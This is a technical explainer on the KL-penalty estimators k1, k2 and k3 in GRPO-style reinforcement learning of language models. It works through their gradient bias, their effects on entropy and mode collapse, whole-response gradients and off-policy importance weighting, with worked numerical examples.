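The sign of k1 shows whether the policy produces a token too often or too rarely compared with the reference model. Token 3 is ten times less probable under the policy than under the reference model, so its k1 is negative, and subtracting k1 from the reward gives the policy a bonus for producing the token. The estimators k2 and k3 are never negative, which is an advantage when estimating a divergence, but they measure only how far apart the two probabilities are, not which is larger. Subtracting either one from the reward therefore penalises token 3, which is already too rare, and makes it rarer.

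With k3 in the reward, the push away from the reference model can continue indefinitely. The update descends on the reverse KL minus the forward KL. In this example the reverse KL can't exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, because the reference model gives every token a probability of at least 0.2. The forward KL goes to infinity as the policy's probability for any token approaches 0, so the difference has no minimum. As token 1 approaches a probability of 1, the average gradient approaches (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) rather than zero, but it increasingly depends on rare samples with very large penalties. By then, most batches would contain only token 1, so every sample would have the same penalty and subtracting the batch average would leave no gradient.

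With k2 or k3 in the reward, the gradient can still have the right sign. In the earlier four-token example, the policy is uniform and the reference model gives one token a probability of 0.97. The correct gradient for that token's logit is −0.858. k2 gives −0.799, and k3 gives −0.138, which is only 16% as large as the correct value. The sign depends on which tokens have the largest penalties, and therefore on how concentrated the policy is compared with the reference model.

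Close to the reference model, both penalties have almost no effect. With r = 1 + δ, they weight each token by about δ²/2 instead of the correct weight of about −δ. A run that starts from the reference model would therefore begin with almost no KL penalty, whichever way the penalties later push the policy.

### Checking the gradients by simulation

Tang and Munos also tested the loss gradients on their 100-option distributions, for which they could compute the exact gradient. As they increased the number of samples, the error of the correct gradient estimate kept falling, while the errors from differentiating k1 and k3 levelled off, as expected from gradient bias.

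They then started the policy away from the reference model and trained it on the KL penalty alone, using four samples per update. The correct gradient reduced the reverse KL. With k1 in the loss, the reverse KL rose, probably because the updates averaged to zero and the parameters drifted at random. With k3 in the loss, it fell, but more slowly than with the correct gradient. Since the forward and reverse KL are both zero at the reference model, minimising either one eventually brings the policy back to it.

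*A Comedy of Estimators* tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss, using a two-parameter model that generates binary sequences. Across 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each, k1 in the reward had low gradient bias. k1 in the loss had high bias but relatively low variance, and k3 had high bias and high variance in both places.

### Is k3 in the loss a bug?

Tang and Munos call k3 in the loss a "bug rather than a design" because the code does not minimise the divergence it estimates. They contrast this with *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026; first posted in May 2025), which treats the direction of the KL as one of several design choices and examines which weighting gives the exact gradient for each. On that view, the forward KL is a legitimate penalty if the developer has chosen it. Zhang and colleagues also criticise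 GRPO's KL term, but because its gradient is biased when the samples come from an older policy.

Liu and colleagues describe the same gradient as a first-order approximation to the correct one. Near r = 1, −log r and 1 − r are almost equal. At r = 1.1, for example, they are −0.095 and −0.1. This agrees with the forward-KL interpretation, since forward and reverse KL have nearly the same gradient when the models are close. The approximation fails when r is far from 1, but the forward-KL interpretation is exact for a single token however far apart the models are.

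They also argue that k3 in the loss is weaker when the policy produces a token too often, because 1 − r can never exceed 1 while −log r has no upper limit. That comparison can mislead, because adding a constant to every weight doesn't change the average gradient, so a weight's effect depends on how far it is from the average weight. For token 1 in the three-token example, the reverse-KL weight is 0.59, which is 0.21 above the average of 0.38. The k3 weight is only 0.44, but its average is zero, so k3 pushes token 1 down about twice as hard. The k3 gradient is also noisier, since its weight has a standard deviation of 1.55, compared with 0.64 for the reverse KL.

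The argument does hold for a token that is very unlikely under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.00001, the policy has raised it to 0.05, and both models put all the remaining probability on one other token. The gradient for the first token's logit is 0.407 with the reverse KL, which is the correct penalty, and 0.050 with k3 in the loss, so the correct penalty pushes the logit down about eight times as hard. The k3 loss can never reduce the effective advantage of a sampled token by more than β. With β = 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, it can't lower an advantage of 1 below 0.96, however small the token's probability under the reference model.

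These differences matter once the policy is also maximising a reward, because the penalties then lead to different optimal policies. With the reverse KL, the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β). With the forward KL, as Tang and Munos explain, it is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − R(y))

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The first formula reduces the probability of low-reward outputs exponentially, and the second only in inverse proportion to c − R(y). Suppose token 1 in the example earns a reward of 1, the other two earn nothing, and β = 0.1. At the reverse-KL optimum, the two unrewarded tokens have a combined probability of about 0.005%. At the forward-KL optimum, they have 4.8%. In Tang and Munos's simulations with random rewards, training with k3 in the loss converged towards the forward-KL optimum.

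Putting k3 in the loss is a bug if the aim is to implement GRPO's published objective, which contains KL(π || π_ref). The gradient does not match that formula, and a β tuned for one divergence will not have the same effect with the other. For a single token, k3 in the loss is also a valid way to minimise the forward KL, and a developer could reasonably choose it to keep the policy from abandoning tokens that the reference model uses. The logged average of k3 is then the wrong number to monitor, because it estimates the reverse KL. The forward KL can be estimated from the same samples, for example by averaging r log r. Choosing k3 deliberately is harder to justify for whole responses, because the policy also determines which partial texts the penalty applies to.

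## Which of these gradients raise entropy, and which lower it?

When k1 is used in the loss, its average gradient is zero for every policy, so on average it has no first-order effect on entropy. Each of the other five combinations raises entropy for some policies and lowers it for others, depending on which tokens the penalty makes less probable and how probable those tokens already are.

### The effect of one small step

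Differentiating the entropy H with respect to the logit z_i of token i gives

∂H/∂z_i = −π_i (log π_i + H)

The policy's entropy H is the average of −log π, so raising a token's logit increases entropy if the token's probability is below e^(−H) and decreases it if the probability is above that threshold. In the three-token example, the policy's probabilities are 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, and the reference model's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The policy's entropy is 0.375 nats and the threshold is 0.687, so only token 1 is above it. The derivatives of entropy with respect to the three logits are −0.243, 0.172 and 0.071.

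A descent step on a penalty changes logit i by −π_i(w_i − w̄) per unit of step size, where w_i is the weight that the penalty puts on token i and w̄ is the policy's average weight. Multiplying each change by its derivative and adding them up gives the first-order change in entropy:

ΔH per unit step = Σ_i π_i² (w_i − w̄)(log π_i + H)

A penalty therefore raises entropy if it puts its largest weights on probable tokens. The factor π_i² makes the most probable tokens count most in the sum. For the correct reverse-KL gradient, the sum is 0.190 × 0.243 + 0.136 × 0.172 + 0.054 × 0.071, or about 0.073.

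The table gives this figure for every combination, and the entropy after a full descent step of size 1. The last column repeats the first-order calculation with the two models' probabilities swapped, so that the policy is the more varied one.

| Penalty | Change in entropy per unit step | Entropy after a step of size 1 (from 0.375) | Change per unit step, models exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss | +0.073 | 0.453 | −0.149 |
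| k3 in the loss | +0.148 | 0.540 | −0.100 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.075 | 0.306 | −0.049 |
| k2 in the reward | −0.035 | 0.342 | −0.100 |

In the original example, k3 in the loss raises entropy twice as fast as the correct gradient, and both faulty reward penalties lower it. The directions and sizes of these effects are specific to this example. If the policy and reference model are swapped, the reference becomes the more peaked of the two, so every penalty that has any average effect lowers entropy, and the correct one lowers it fastest.

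The faulty reward penalties can also raise entropy. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the reference model gives them 0.001 and 0.999. The k3 values are 5.40 and 0.58, so subtracting k3 from the reward mostly penalises the first token, which the policy favours. Its probability falls towards ½ and entropy rises. Using k2 in the reward has the same effect. The three-token example differs because the penalty there fell mainly on tokens the policy had nearly dropped.

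k1 in the loss has no average effect, but it does change entropy from one sample to the next. Its gradient always pushes down the token that the policy has just sampled. In the three-token example, the first-order change is +0.039 if that token is token 1, −0.375 if it is token 2 and −0.274 if it is token 3. Weighted by how often each token comes up, the three cancel exactly.

The reward's effect on entropy follows the same rule with the sign reversed. Cui and colleagues found that entropy falls when tokens with high advantages also have high probabilities, according to the summary in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025). If token 1 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing, the reward gradient changes entropy by −0.036 per unit step. With β = 0.2, the correct penalty adds back 0.015 and k3 in the loss adds back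 0.030, so entropy still falls in both cases. Holding entropy steady at this point would require a β of about 0.49 with the correct penalty and 0.24 with k3 in the loss.

All these figures are calculated with the logits as free parameters. In a language model, the same parameters produce the logits at every position, so an update for one token also changes the probabilities at other positions.

### What one sampled token contributes

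The averages above include rare tokens, which a real batch may not contain. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the weights on a single sampled token, which are log(π/π_ref) for the correct gradient and 1 − π_ref/π for k3 in the loss. A positive weight pushes the token's probability down.

| π/π_ref | Correct weight | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
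| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −9.00 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −99.0 |

When r = π_ref/π is close to 1, the k3 weight is only about ½(r − 1)² lower than the correct one. The gap grows without limit for tokens that the policy has almost dropped. Liu and colleagues warn of very large updates when the policy samples a token it has suppressed. They also warn of the weaker regularisation of favoured tokens described earlier, which they expect late in training.

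The claim about weaker regularisation is correct for most batches but can be wrong on average. In an example with two tokens, the reference model gives the first a probability of 0.09, and the reward keeps making it more probable. The table shows how strongly each penalty pushes down the first token's logit on average.

| Policy's probability for the first token | Correct gradient | k3 in the loss |
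|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.148 | 0.110 |
| 0.5 | 0.578 | 0.410 |
| 0.9 | 0.406 | 0.810 |
| 0.99 | 0.068 | 0.900 |

Early on, the correct penalty resists sharpening more strongly than k3 in the loss. By the time the first token's probability reaches 0.9, k3 pushes back twice as hard as the correct penalty on average, and at 0.99 thirteen times as hard. But at 0.99, k3 resists weakly in most updates and very strongly in a few, because 99% of its push comes from draws of the second token, which the policy produces once in a hundred samples. A batch of 16 has an 85% chance of containing no such draws. In those batches, the correct weight pushes the first logit down by 0.024 and the k3 weight by only 0.009, and subtracting the batch average would cancel both.

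Tokens that the policy has nearly dropped show the same pattern. In the three-token example, token 3 has a probability of 0.02, and 72% of batches of 16 do not contain it. Those batches change its logit by less than 0.01 on average, whichever penalty the developer uses. If the token appears once, that sample raises its logit by about 0.14 with the correct weight and 0.55 with k3. Token 3 makes up only 2% of the samples but accounts for a third of the average entropy gain from k3 in the loss.

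The difference grows as the policy collapses. Suppose the policy gives token 1 a probability of 0.9998 and the other two 0.0001 each. On average, k3 in the loss still raises token 3's logit by 0.20 per unit step, because the average increase is π_ref − π and π_ref has not changed. The correct gradient raises it by only 0.0008, because its weight is multiplied by π. k3 in the loss is therefore far better on average at restoring a dropped token, but the whole effect depends on a draw that happens once in 10,000 samples and has a weight of about −2,000. Training code that limits the size of each gradient, a common safeguard, would remove most of the effect.

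### Where each penalty leaves the policy

One gradient step shows whether entropy rises or falls, but the final entropy depends on where the reward and the penalty balance. At that point, the update no longer shifts probability between tokens, so reward minus β times the penalty's weight must be the same for every token.

With the correct gradient, the weight is log(π/π_ref). A token whose reward is lower by 1 must have a weight lower by 1/β, so its ratio π/π_ref is smaller by a factor of e^(1/β). This gives the reverse-KL optimum from the previous section, proportional to π_ref exp(R/β).

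With k3 in the loss, the weight is 1 − π_ref/π. It falls by 1/β when π_ref/π rises by just 1/β, so for small β the token's probability settles near β times its reference probability. The exact optimum is β π_ref/(c − R), the forward-KL formula from Tang and Munos. Losing tokens therefore keep a probability roughly proportional to β under the forward KL, rather than one exponentially small in 1/β as under the reverse KL.

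The optimal policies below are for the three-token example, with a reward of 1 for token 1 and 0 for the others. The reference model's entropy is 1.030 nats.

| β | Reverse KL: probability of tokens 2 and 3 | Reverse KL: entropy | Forward KL: probability of tokens 2 and 3 | Forward KL: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.763 | 29.3% | 0.802 |
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 0.446 | 19.1% | 0.616 |
| 0.2 | 0.67% | 0.045 | 9.0% | 0.363 |
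| 0.04 | about 10⁻⁹% | below 0.001 | 2.0% | 0.110 |

At β = 0.2, the forward-KL optimum has eight times the entropy of the reverse-KL optimum. All of the extra entropy comes from tokens with zero reward, and the expected reward is 0.91, compared with 0.99 for the reverse-KL optimum.

The other combinations have no comparable optimum. With k1 in the loss, the KL term has no effect on average, so the reward drives the policy to put all its probability on token 1, and entropy falls to zero. With k3 in the reward, the objective can increase without limit as the policy's probability for any token that the reference model uses approaches zero.

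### Does the objective itself ask for low entropy?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the loss of diversity in training is often what the objective prescribes, even with perfect optimisation, unlimited compute and high-quality data. They prove that the gradient of the reverse-KL objective is −β times the gradient of KL(π || G), where G is the optimal policy above. Training therefore pulls the policy towards G, and the final entropy depends on the shape of G. The probabilities of any two answers under G satisfy

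log[G(y₁)/G(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β

When β is small, a small difference in reward becomes an enormous difference in probability. If the reference model gives two answers the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with β = 0.001 the better answer is e^100 (about 3 × 10⁴³) times as probable. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so the value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

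If the rewards are equal, the second term vanishes and the answers keep the proportions they had under the reference model. This is usual in mathematics training, where every correct answer earns a reward of 1. If the reference model produces one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, whatever the value of β. The same is true of the forward-KL optimum.

A rare answer with a higher reward can become more probable than a common one only if β is low enough. In one simulation, the common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference model, and the rare one had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The formula makes them equally probable at β ≈ 0.132. As predicted, the preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

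GX-Chen and colleagues also argue against choosing the forward KL on the grounds that it is "mass-covering". The label describes what happens when a model is too simple to match its target, as when a single bell curve has to fit a distribution with two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks with either divergence. They also prove that maximising reward with a forward-KL penalty is not, in general, equivalent to minimising a forward KL to any fixed target, so the mass-covering intuition does not apply. In their account, the direction of the KL determines the family of optimal policies, and β, the reward scale and the reference probabilities determine how varied the optimal policy is.

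In their language-model experiment, they asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the two answers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model preferred.

The formula explains only part of this result. It predicts that the ratio of 1s to 2s will stay where the starting model had it, so a run that ends with only 1s has narrowed its answers more than the objective requires, unless the starting model hardly ever answered 2. A run that settles on 2 has moved against the objective. Gradient ascent may explain both outcomes. The average gradient on an answer's logit is its probability times its advantage, so of two equally good answers, the more probable one gets the larger update. The gap between them widens until the reward levels off, and a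 small β does little to close it afterwards. Sampling noise can determine which answer becomes more probable.

They also propose a remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation. It adjusts the reward of every answer that scores above a threshold so that, by the formula, all these good answers have the same probability in the optimal policy. An answer that the reference model rarely produces gets a bonus of β times the difference between its reference log-probability and the highest reference log-probability among the good answers. With this adjustment, many runs on the integer task gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. In a second test, they trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer open-ended chat prompts. The number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.14 with the adjusted reward and a reverse-KL penalty, 4.62 with the adjusted reward and a forward-KL penalty, and 3.88 for the same type of algorithm without the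 adjustment. The standard errors are about 0.24, so only the forward-KL increase is distinguishable from noise.

The KL penalty is less to blame for mode collapse than the paper's title suggests in calling KL-regularised training "designed to mode collapse". *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the reward term, and describes KL regularisation as only an opposing force that needs careful tuning. The equal-reward case supports this reading. Suppose tokens 1 and 2 in the three-token example both earn a reward of 1. Without a penalty, any split between them is optimal, even one that drops token 2. With either KL penalty, however small β is, the optimum keeps them in the ratio 5 to 3, and its entropy cannot fall below 0.66 nats. The penalty preserves the reference model's variety among the correct answers,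 which is small if that model strongly preferred one of them.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), by contrast, overstates how well reverse KL prevents collapse. It correctly proves that the reverse-KL optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference model does, but concludes from this that the policy cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution. A nonzero probability can still be negligible. At β = 0.04, tokens 2 and 3 together would appear about once in 70 billion samples.

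### Strength or direction?

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) disagree with GX-Chen and colleagues about how much the type of divergence matters. In *The Choice of Divergence*, they argue that researchers have neglected it as a remedy for the loss of diversity. They want to stop training from lowering the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, which often happens even as the model's accuracy on a single attempt improves.

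On the three-token example, GX-Chen and colleagues are right. Switching from reverse to forward KL at β = 0.2 raises the final entropy from 0.045 to 0.363, which seems to support Li and colleagues, but keeping the reverse KL and raising β to 0.43 produces exactly the same policy. If every reward is 0 or 1, either optimum multiplies the reference probabilities of all the correct answers by one factor and those of all the wrong answers by another. For a single prompt, the two penalties can therefore produce the same set of policies, and the direction only changes which β leads to which policy.

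No single β makes the reverse KL match the forward KL across a set of prompts, because the equivalent β depends on how often the reference model is correct. In the example it is correct half the time. On a harder prompt, where it is correct only 1% of the time, the optimal accuracy at β = 0.2 is 60% with the reverse KL and 80% with the forward KL. To reach 80%, the reverse KL would need a lower β, 0.17, whereas in the example it needed a higher one. If the harder prompt has only one wrong answer, the forward-KL optimum now has the lower entropy, at 0.50 nats against 0.67. At the same β, the forward KL therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model than the reverse KL does on the easier prompt, and lets it move further away on the harder one. This is consistent with the weights on single tokens, because the k3 weight never exceeds 1, however much the policy raises the probability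 of a rare answer. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the forward-KL optimum can give probability to an answer that the reference model never produces, if that answer has a higher reward than every answer the reference model can produce.

The two penalties differ more when rewards are graded. In the earlier case of two equally familiar answers with rewards 0.1 apart and β = 0.001, the better answer is 200 times as probable as the other under the forward KL and about 3 × 10⁴³ times as probable under the reverse KL. Either policy gives the better answer on at least 99.5% of attempts, so neither is diverse by GX-Chen and colleagues' definition, which requires all high-reward answers to have a high probability. But the other answer's small probability matters for the problem that concerns Li and colleagues. If that answer is the one a user needs, 100 attempts have a 39%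 chance of including it under the forward-KL policy and practically none under the reverse-KL policy.

An entropy bonus does not avoid the problem either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that replacing the KL penalty with a bonus of strength η makes the optimal policy proportional to exp(R/η), which is still exponentially sensitive to differences in reward. In the three-token example, a bonus of strength 0.2 gives an entropy of 0.080 nats, compared with 0.045 for the reverse KL and 0.363 for the forward KL.

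A correct gradient therefore does not necessarily produce more entropy. It moves the policy towards the optimum of the stated objective, which can be almost deterministic when β is small. If a developer replaces k3 with k2 in the loss and leaves β at 0.2, the loss would implement the intended penalty, but the final entropy in the three-token example would be 0.045 nats instead of 0.363. Restoring the earlier entropy on that prompt would require more than doubling β.

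## What changes for whole sequences and for samples from an older policy?

The gradients derived so far are for a single token drawn from the current policy. In a full response, each token is also part of the context for every later token. Training code also often takes several optimiser steps on one batch of responses, so after the first step the samples come from an older policy. Both differences change which KL terms give the correct gradient.

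### The gradient for a whole response

Let d_t = log π(y_t | h_t) − log π_ref(y_t | h_t) be the log-ratio of the token at position t, which is the k1 estimate for that token. The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, and ∇log π of the response is the sum of its tokens' gradients. The reverse-KL gradient is therefore

∇KL(π || π_ref) = E_π[(Σ_s d_s)(Σ_t ∇log π(y_t | h_t))]

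Multiplying out the brackets pairs every log-ratio with every token. If the log-ratio comes from an earlier position than the token (s < t), the pair averages to zero, because h_t already fixes d_s and the average of ∇log π(y_t | h_t) is zero. The remaining pairs give

∇KL(π || π_ref) = E_π[Σ_t (d_t + d_{t+1} + … + d_T) ∇log π(y_t | h_t)]

Each token's weight is the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. PPO credits each token with the rewards that come after it, so a KL penalty in its reward already works this way.

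A per-token loss keeps only d_t. Tang and Munos show that even a loss with the correct gradient for every token, such as k2, gives only part of the gradient for the whole response. Summing over the vocabulary at each position gives the exact next-token divergence, but it has the same limitation because it still treats the preceding text as fixed.

Using k1 in the reward is therefore equivalent to using k2 in the loss for a single token, but not for a whole response. To get the full gradient from k2, the code has to add up the tokens' log-ratios d_t before squaring, which gives ½(Σ_t d_t)², instead of squaring each one first.

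### What a per-token loss leaves out

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A or B, the second is one of four other tokens, and the reference model is uniform at both positions. Every response that starts with A gets a reward of 1. Of the four responses that start with B, one gets 1 and the others get 0. Let β = 0.2.

At the second position, the two gradients agree because no tokens follow it. The optimal policy stays uniform after A. After B, it gives the rewarded token a probability of 98%, which puts it 1.27 nats from the reference model.

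The gradients differ at the first position. The full gradient penalizes choosing B by the 1.27 nats, and the optimal policy chooses B 20% of the time. The per-token loss counts only the first token's own log-ratio. B's average reward is 0.98, so it then looks almost as good as A, and the policy settles on B 48% of the time. The full gradient gives higher response entropy than the per-token loss (1.63 nats versus 1.48) and a slightly higher expected reward.

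The entropy bonus inside the KL penalty loses the same part of its gradient. An early token can raise the entropy of a response by leading to text with many plausible continuations. A per-token loss can spread out the next-token distribution at each position the policy reaches, but it doesn't train the policy to choose tokens that lead to such text.

The missing part can also lower entropy. If the policy's continuations after B were more varied than those of a sharply peaked reference model, the divergence after B would again be large. The full gradient would steer the policy away from B and towards less varied text.

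With no reward, the full and per-token gradients both have the reference model as their target, because every next-token divergence is zero there. In a distillation experiment, however, Tang and Munos found that the full gradient reduced the divergence faster.

### Cumulative and leave-one-out forms

The full gradient is noisier because each token's weight can include many unrelated terms. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the first token's weight is the sum of 1,000 log-ratios, most of which have little to do with that token. Tang and Munos give two ways to reduce the noise. One is their cumulative form, the formula above, which omits the pairs that average to zero. In this example, that reduces the number of pairs from 1,000,000 to 500,500.

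Their leave-one-out form keeps all the pairs but subtracts a baseline from each response's total log-ratio D_i:

(1/n) Σ_i (D_i − average of D over the other n − 1 responses) Σ_t ∇log π(y_{i,t} | h_{i,t})

The two methods are hard to combine because a baseline for the cumulative form would have to predict the remaining log-ratios from each partial response. The other responses in the batch don't readily provide that prediction, since their partial texts differ. PPO's critic can learn to make it, but GRPO has no critic.

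The penalty is also on a different scale with the full gradient than with a per-token loss. If the log-ratios average 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, the average weight on the first token is 0.01 with a per-token loss and 10 with the full gradient. A baseline removes the part that all responses share, but the differences between responses also grow with length. A β chosen for a per-token loss is therefore unlikely to suit the full gradient.

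### Adding the later log-ratios to GRPO

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, work out where the sum of log-ratios belongs in GRPO. The difficulty is that GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The average reward gradient is then

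∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

GRPO therefore maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. The division multiplies the reward gradient by 2 when p = 0.5 and by about 10 when p = 0.01. If the KL penalty is part of the reward before normalisation, the division also rescales the penalty, by a factor that varies between prompts. Yao and colleagues conclude that the resulting update no longer optimises GRPO's reward objective minus β times the KL.

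Their conclusion conflicts with the recommendation of Liu and colleagues to include the KL estimate in the reward before normalising. That method does keep the ratio of reward to penalty constant within a group, but it breaks down when every response in the group earns the same reward. The only differences then come from the penalty, −βD_i, and normalisation turns them into

−(D_i − mean of D) / (standard deviation of D)

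When the policy gets a question right every time or wrong every time, β cancels, so tiny differences in log-ratio produce advantages as large as those that normally separate right answers from wrong ones. This is common on very easy and very hard questions.

Yao and colleagues instead compute GRPO's advantage from the reward alone and then subtract β(d_t + … + d_T) from the advantage of token t. The method needs no critic and no extra passes through either model. They report that, on mathematics problems, it kept entropy higher and the policy closer to the reference model than KL penalties in the loss did.

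The general formula also covers k3. The current token keeps the weight d_t, while k3 estimates replace the log-ratios of the later tokens. Each k3 estimate has the same average as the log-ratio it replaces, so the expected gradient is unchanged. Differentiating k3 as a per-token loss omits all the later tokens' terms.

### What k3 in the loss does to a sequence

With k3 in a per-token loss, the average gradient for a response is

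E_π[Σ_t ∇KL(π_ref(· | h_t) || π(· | h_t))]

where ∇ acts only on the next-token distributions. At each position this is a forward-KL gradient, but the policy writes the preceding text h_t. In the forward KL for whole responses, the reference model would write it. Tang and Munos conclude that k3 in the loss doesn't give even part of the gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence.

This weakens the case for choosing k3 to preserve variety. Suppose the reference model starts half its responses with A, but the policy now does so only once in 10,000. The forward KL for whole responses would give half its weight to responses that start with A. k3 in the loss gives them one ten-thousandth, so it does almost nothing to keep the policy's continuations after A close to the reference model's. It still pushes up the probability of A itself, but only through rare samples.

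### Samples from an older policy

Developers usually generate a large batch of responses and split it into smaller batches for several updates, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) explains. Let π_old be the policy that generated the batch. At the first update, π equals π_old, but each update moves π further from π_old.

Importance weighting corrects for this difference. Multiplying a quantity f by w = π(y)/π_old(y) turns an average over the old policy's tokens into an average over the current policy's:

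E_old[w·f] = Σ_y π_old(y) · [π(y)/π_old(y)] · f(y) = E_π[f]

GRPO applies w to the reward term but not to the KL term, which Zhang and colleagues identify as an error. The effect of this omission depends on which estimator the loss uses. The derivations below take the preceding tokens as given and consider only the next token.

With k1, the loss is E_old[log π − log π_ref]. Only log π depends on the parameters being trained, so the reference model has no effect on the gradient. The remaining term can be rewritten as

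E_old[log π] = −H(π_old) − KL(π_old || π)

Minimising k1 on samples from the older policy π_old increases KL(π_old || π), which has no upper limit. The gradient for logit j is π_old(j) − π(j), which is zero at the first update. After that, gradient descent raises the logits of tokens that have become more likely since π_old generated the batch and lowers the logits of those that have become less likely. If the reward has made the policy more peaked, k1 in the loss therefore makes it even more peaked.

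The push is proportional to β and to the difference between π and π_old, and it resets to zero with each new batch. It should therefore be small when a developer takes only a few small steps per batch. It matters more in asynchronous training, where samples can come from a policy many updates old.

With k2, the loss is ½E_old[(log r)²], which is smallest when π = π_ref. It still pulls the policy towards the reference model, but weights each token by its probability under the old policy. Tang and Munos cite results showing that the squared log-ratio is the only penalty that keeps the optimal policy unchanged when another policy generates the samples. At the reverse-KL optimum, R − β log(π/π_ref) is the same for every response, so subtracting the batch average leaves zero for every sample, whichever policy generated it. GRPO's loss lacks this property in later updates on a batch, because it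 weights the reward term by w but not the KL term.

With k3, the loss is also smallest at the reference model, but its gradient is E_old[(1 − r)∇log π]. The 1 gives the same push away from π_old as k1 does. The r gives a pull towards the reference model, and the strength of that pull for each token is

π_old(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y)

On-policy, this expression simplifies to π_ref(y), so it cannot exceed 1. Off-policy, it grows without limit if the updates reduce π(y) towards zero, because the batch still contains the token as often as the old policy produced it.

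The table applies this to the earlier three-token example, where the current policy has probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 and the reference model has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The samples come from an assumed older policy with probabilities of 0.8, 0.14 and 0.06, so the current policy is more peaked than the one that generated them.

| KL term in the loss | Gradient, token 1 | Gradient, token 2 | Gradient, token 3 | Change in entropy per unit step |
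|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reverse-KL gradient | 0.190 | −0.136 | −0.054 | +0.073 |
| k1, unweighted | −0.100 | 0.060 | 0.040 | −0.037 |
| k2, unweighted | 0.338 | −0.197 | −0.141 | +0.126 |
| k3, unweighted | 0.868 | −0.339 | −0.529 | +0.307 |

k1 in the loss now lowers entropy, whereas on-policy it has no effect on average. The unweighted k3 term raises token 3 almost ten times as hard as the correct gradient. This makes the penalty stronger than β suggests, by an amount that changes with each update to the policy.

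The logged estimates are also wrong when they are averaged over the old samples, where k1 gives 0.147 nats and k3 gives 0.716, compared with a true KL of 0.377. The documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* states that the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens are sampled from the distribution that supplies their log-probabilities.

### Putting the weight inside the gradient

Multiplying k3 by w and differentiating the product corrects the gradient at each position. Since ∇w = w∇log π, the product rule gives

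∇(w·k3) = w·k3·∇log π + w(1 − r)∇log π = −w log r · ∇log π

The r − 1 in k3 cancels the 1 − r from its derivative. Averaging the result over the old policy's tokens gives E_π[−log r · ∇log π], the reverse-KL gradient.

The weight w also corrects the on-policy error in GRPO's KL term. At the first update, w equals 1 for every token, so including it doesn't change the value of the loss. But its derivative is not zero, and it adds the product-rule term that is normally missing from the gradient when k3 is used in the loss. If the code detaches w, that term disappears and the gradient is that of the forward KL.

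The next table gives the average gradient for each estimator at a given position. Where an entry refers to an average, the gradient is the gradient of that average.

| Estimator in the loss | No weight | w detached | w differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | pushes π away from π_old | zero | reverse KL (correct) |
| k2 | E_old[k2] | reverse KL (correct) | E_π[k2] |
| k3 | E_old[k3] | forward KL | reverse KL (correct) |

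k2 needs the opposite treatment from k1 and k3. On its own it already has the correct gradient, so it needs the weight only to correct for the older samples. Differentiating w as well would add the value-bias gradient that makes k2 unsuitable as a reward penalty.

A related form, k3+, has the value of k3 and the gradient of k2. If sg() marks a detached quantity, it is

k3+ = k2 − sg(k2) + sg(k3)

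The two k2 terms cancel in the value but not in the gradient, so a developer can log an unbiased, low-variance estimate and still train on the correct gradient for each token. As with k2, w must be detached in k3+. If w were differentiated, the weight on ∇log π would be w(k3 − log r). For token 3 in the example, that changes the weight from −2.30w to +4.39w, so the penalty would make this token rarer, even though it is already ten times too rare. k3+ also has the gradient of a per-token loss, so it omits each token's effect on later tokens.

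### k3 as an unnormalised KL

Zhang and colleagues derive the weights for both directions of KL in a framework they call Regularized Policy Gradient. One of their results is that k3 is exactly the "unnormalized KL", a version of the divergence for quantities that need not sum to one:

UKL(π || π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + Σ_y [π_ref(y) − π(y)]

The second sum corrects for any difference between the two totals. Factoring π(y) out of each term gives π(y)(−log r + r − 1), so the whole expression is the average of k3. For two probability distributions, the correction is zero and the unnormalised KL equals the ordinary KL, so k3 still estimates the ordinary KL. The r − 1 term, which Schulman added to reduce noise, can also be interpreted as one token's share of the correction.

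The two versions have different gradients on individual samples. The gradient of w·k1, the weighted loss for the ordinary KL, is w(1 − log r)∇log π, while that of w·k3, for the unnormalised KL, is −w log r ∇log π. Both are correct on average, but the extra w in the gradient of w·k1 usually adds noise when the two models are close.

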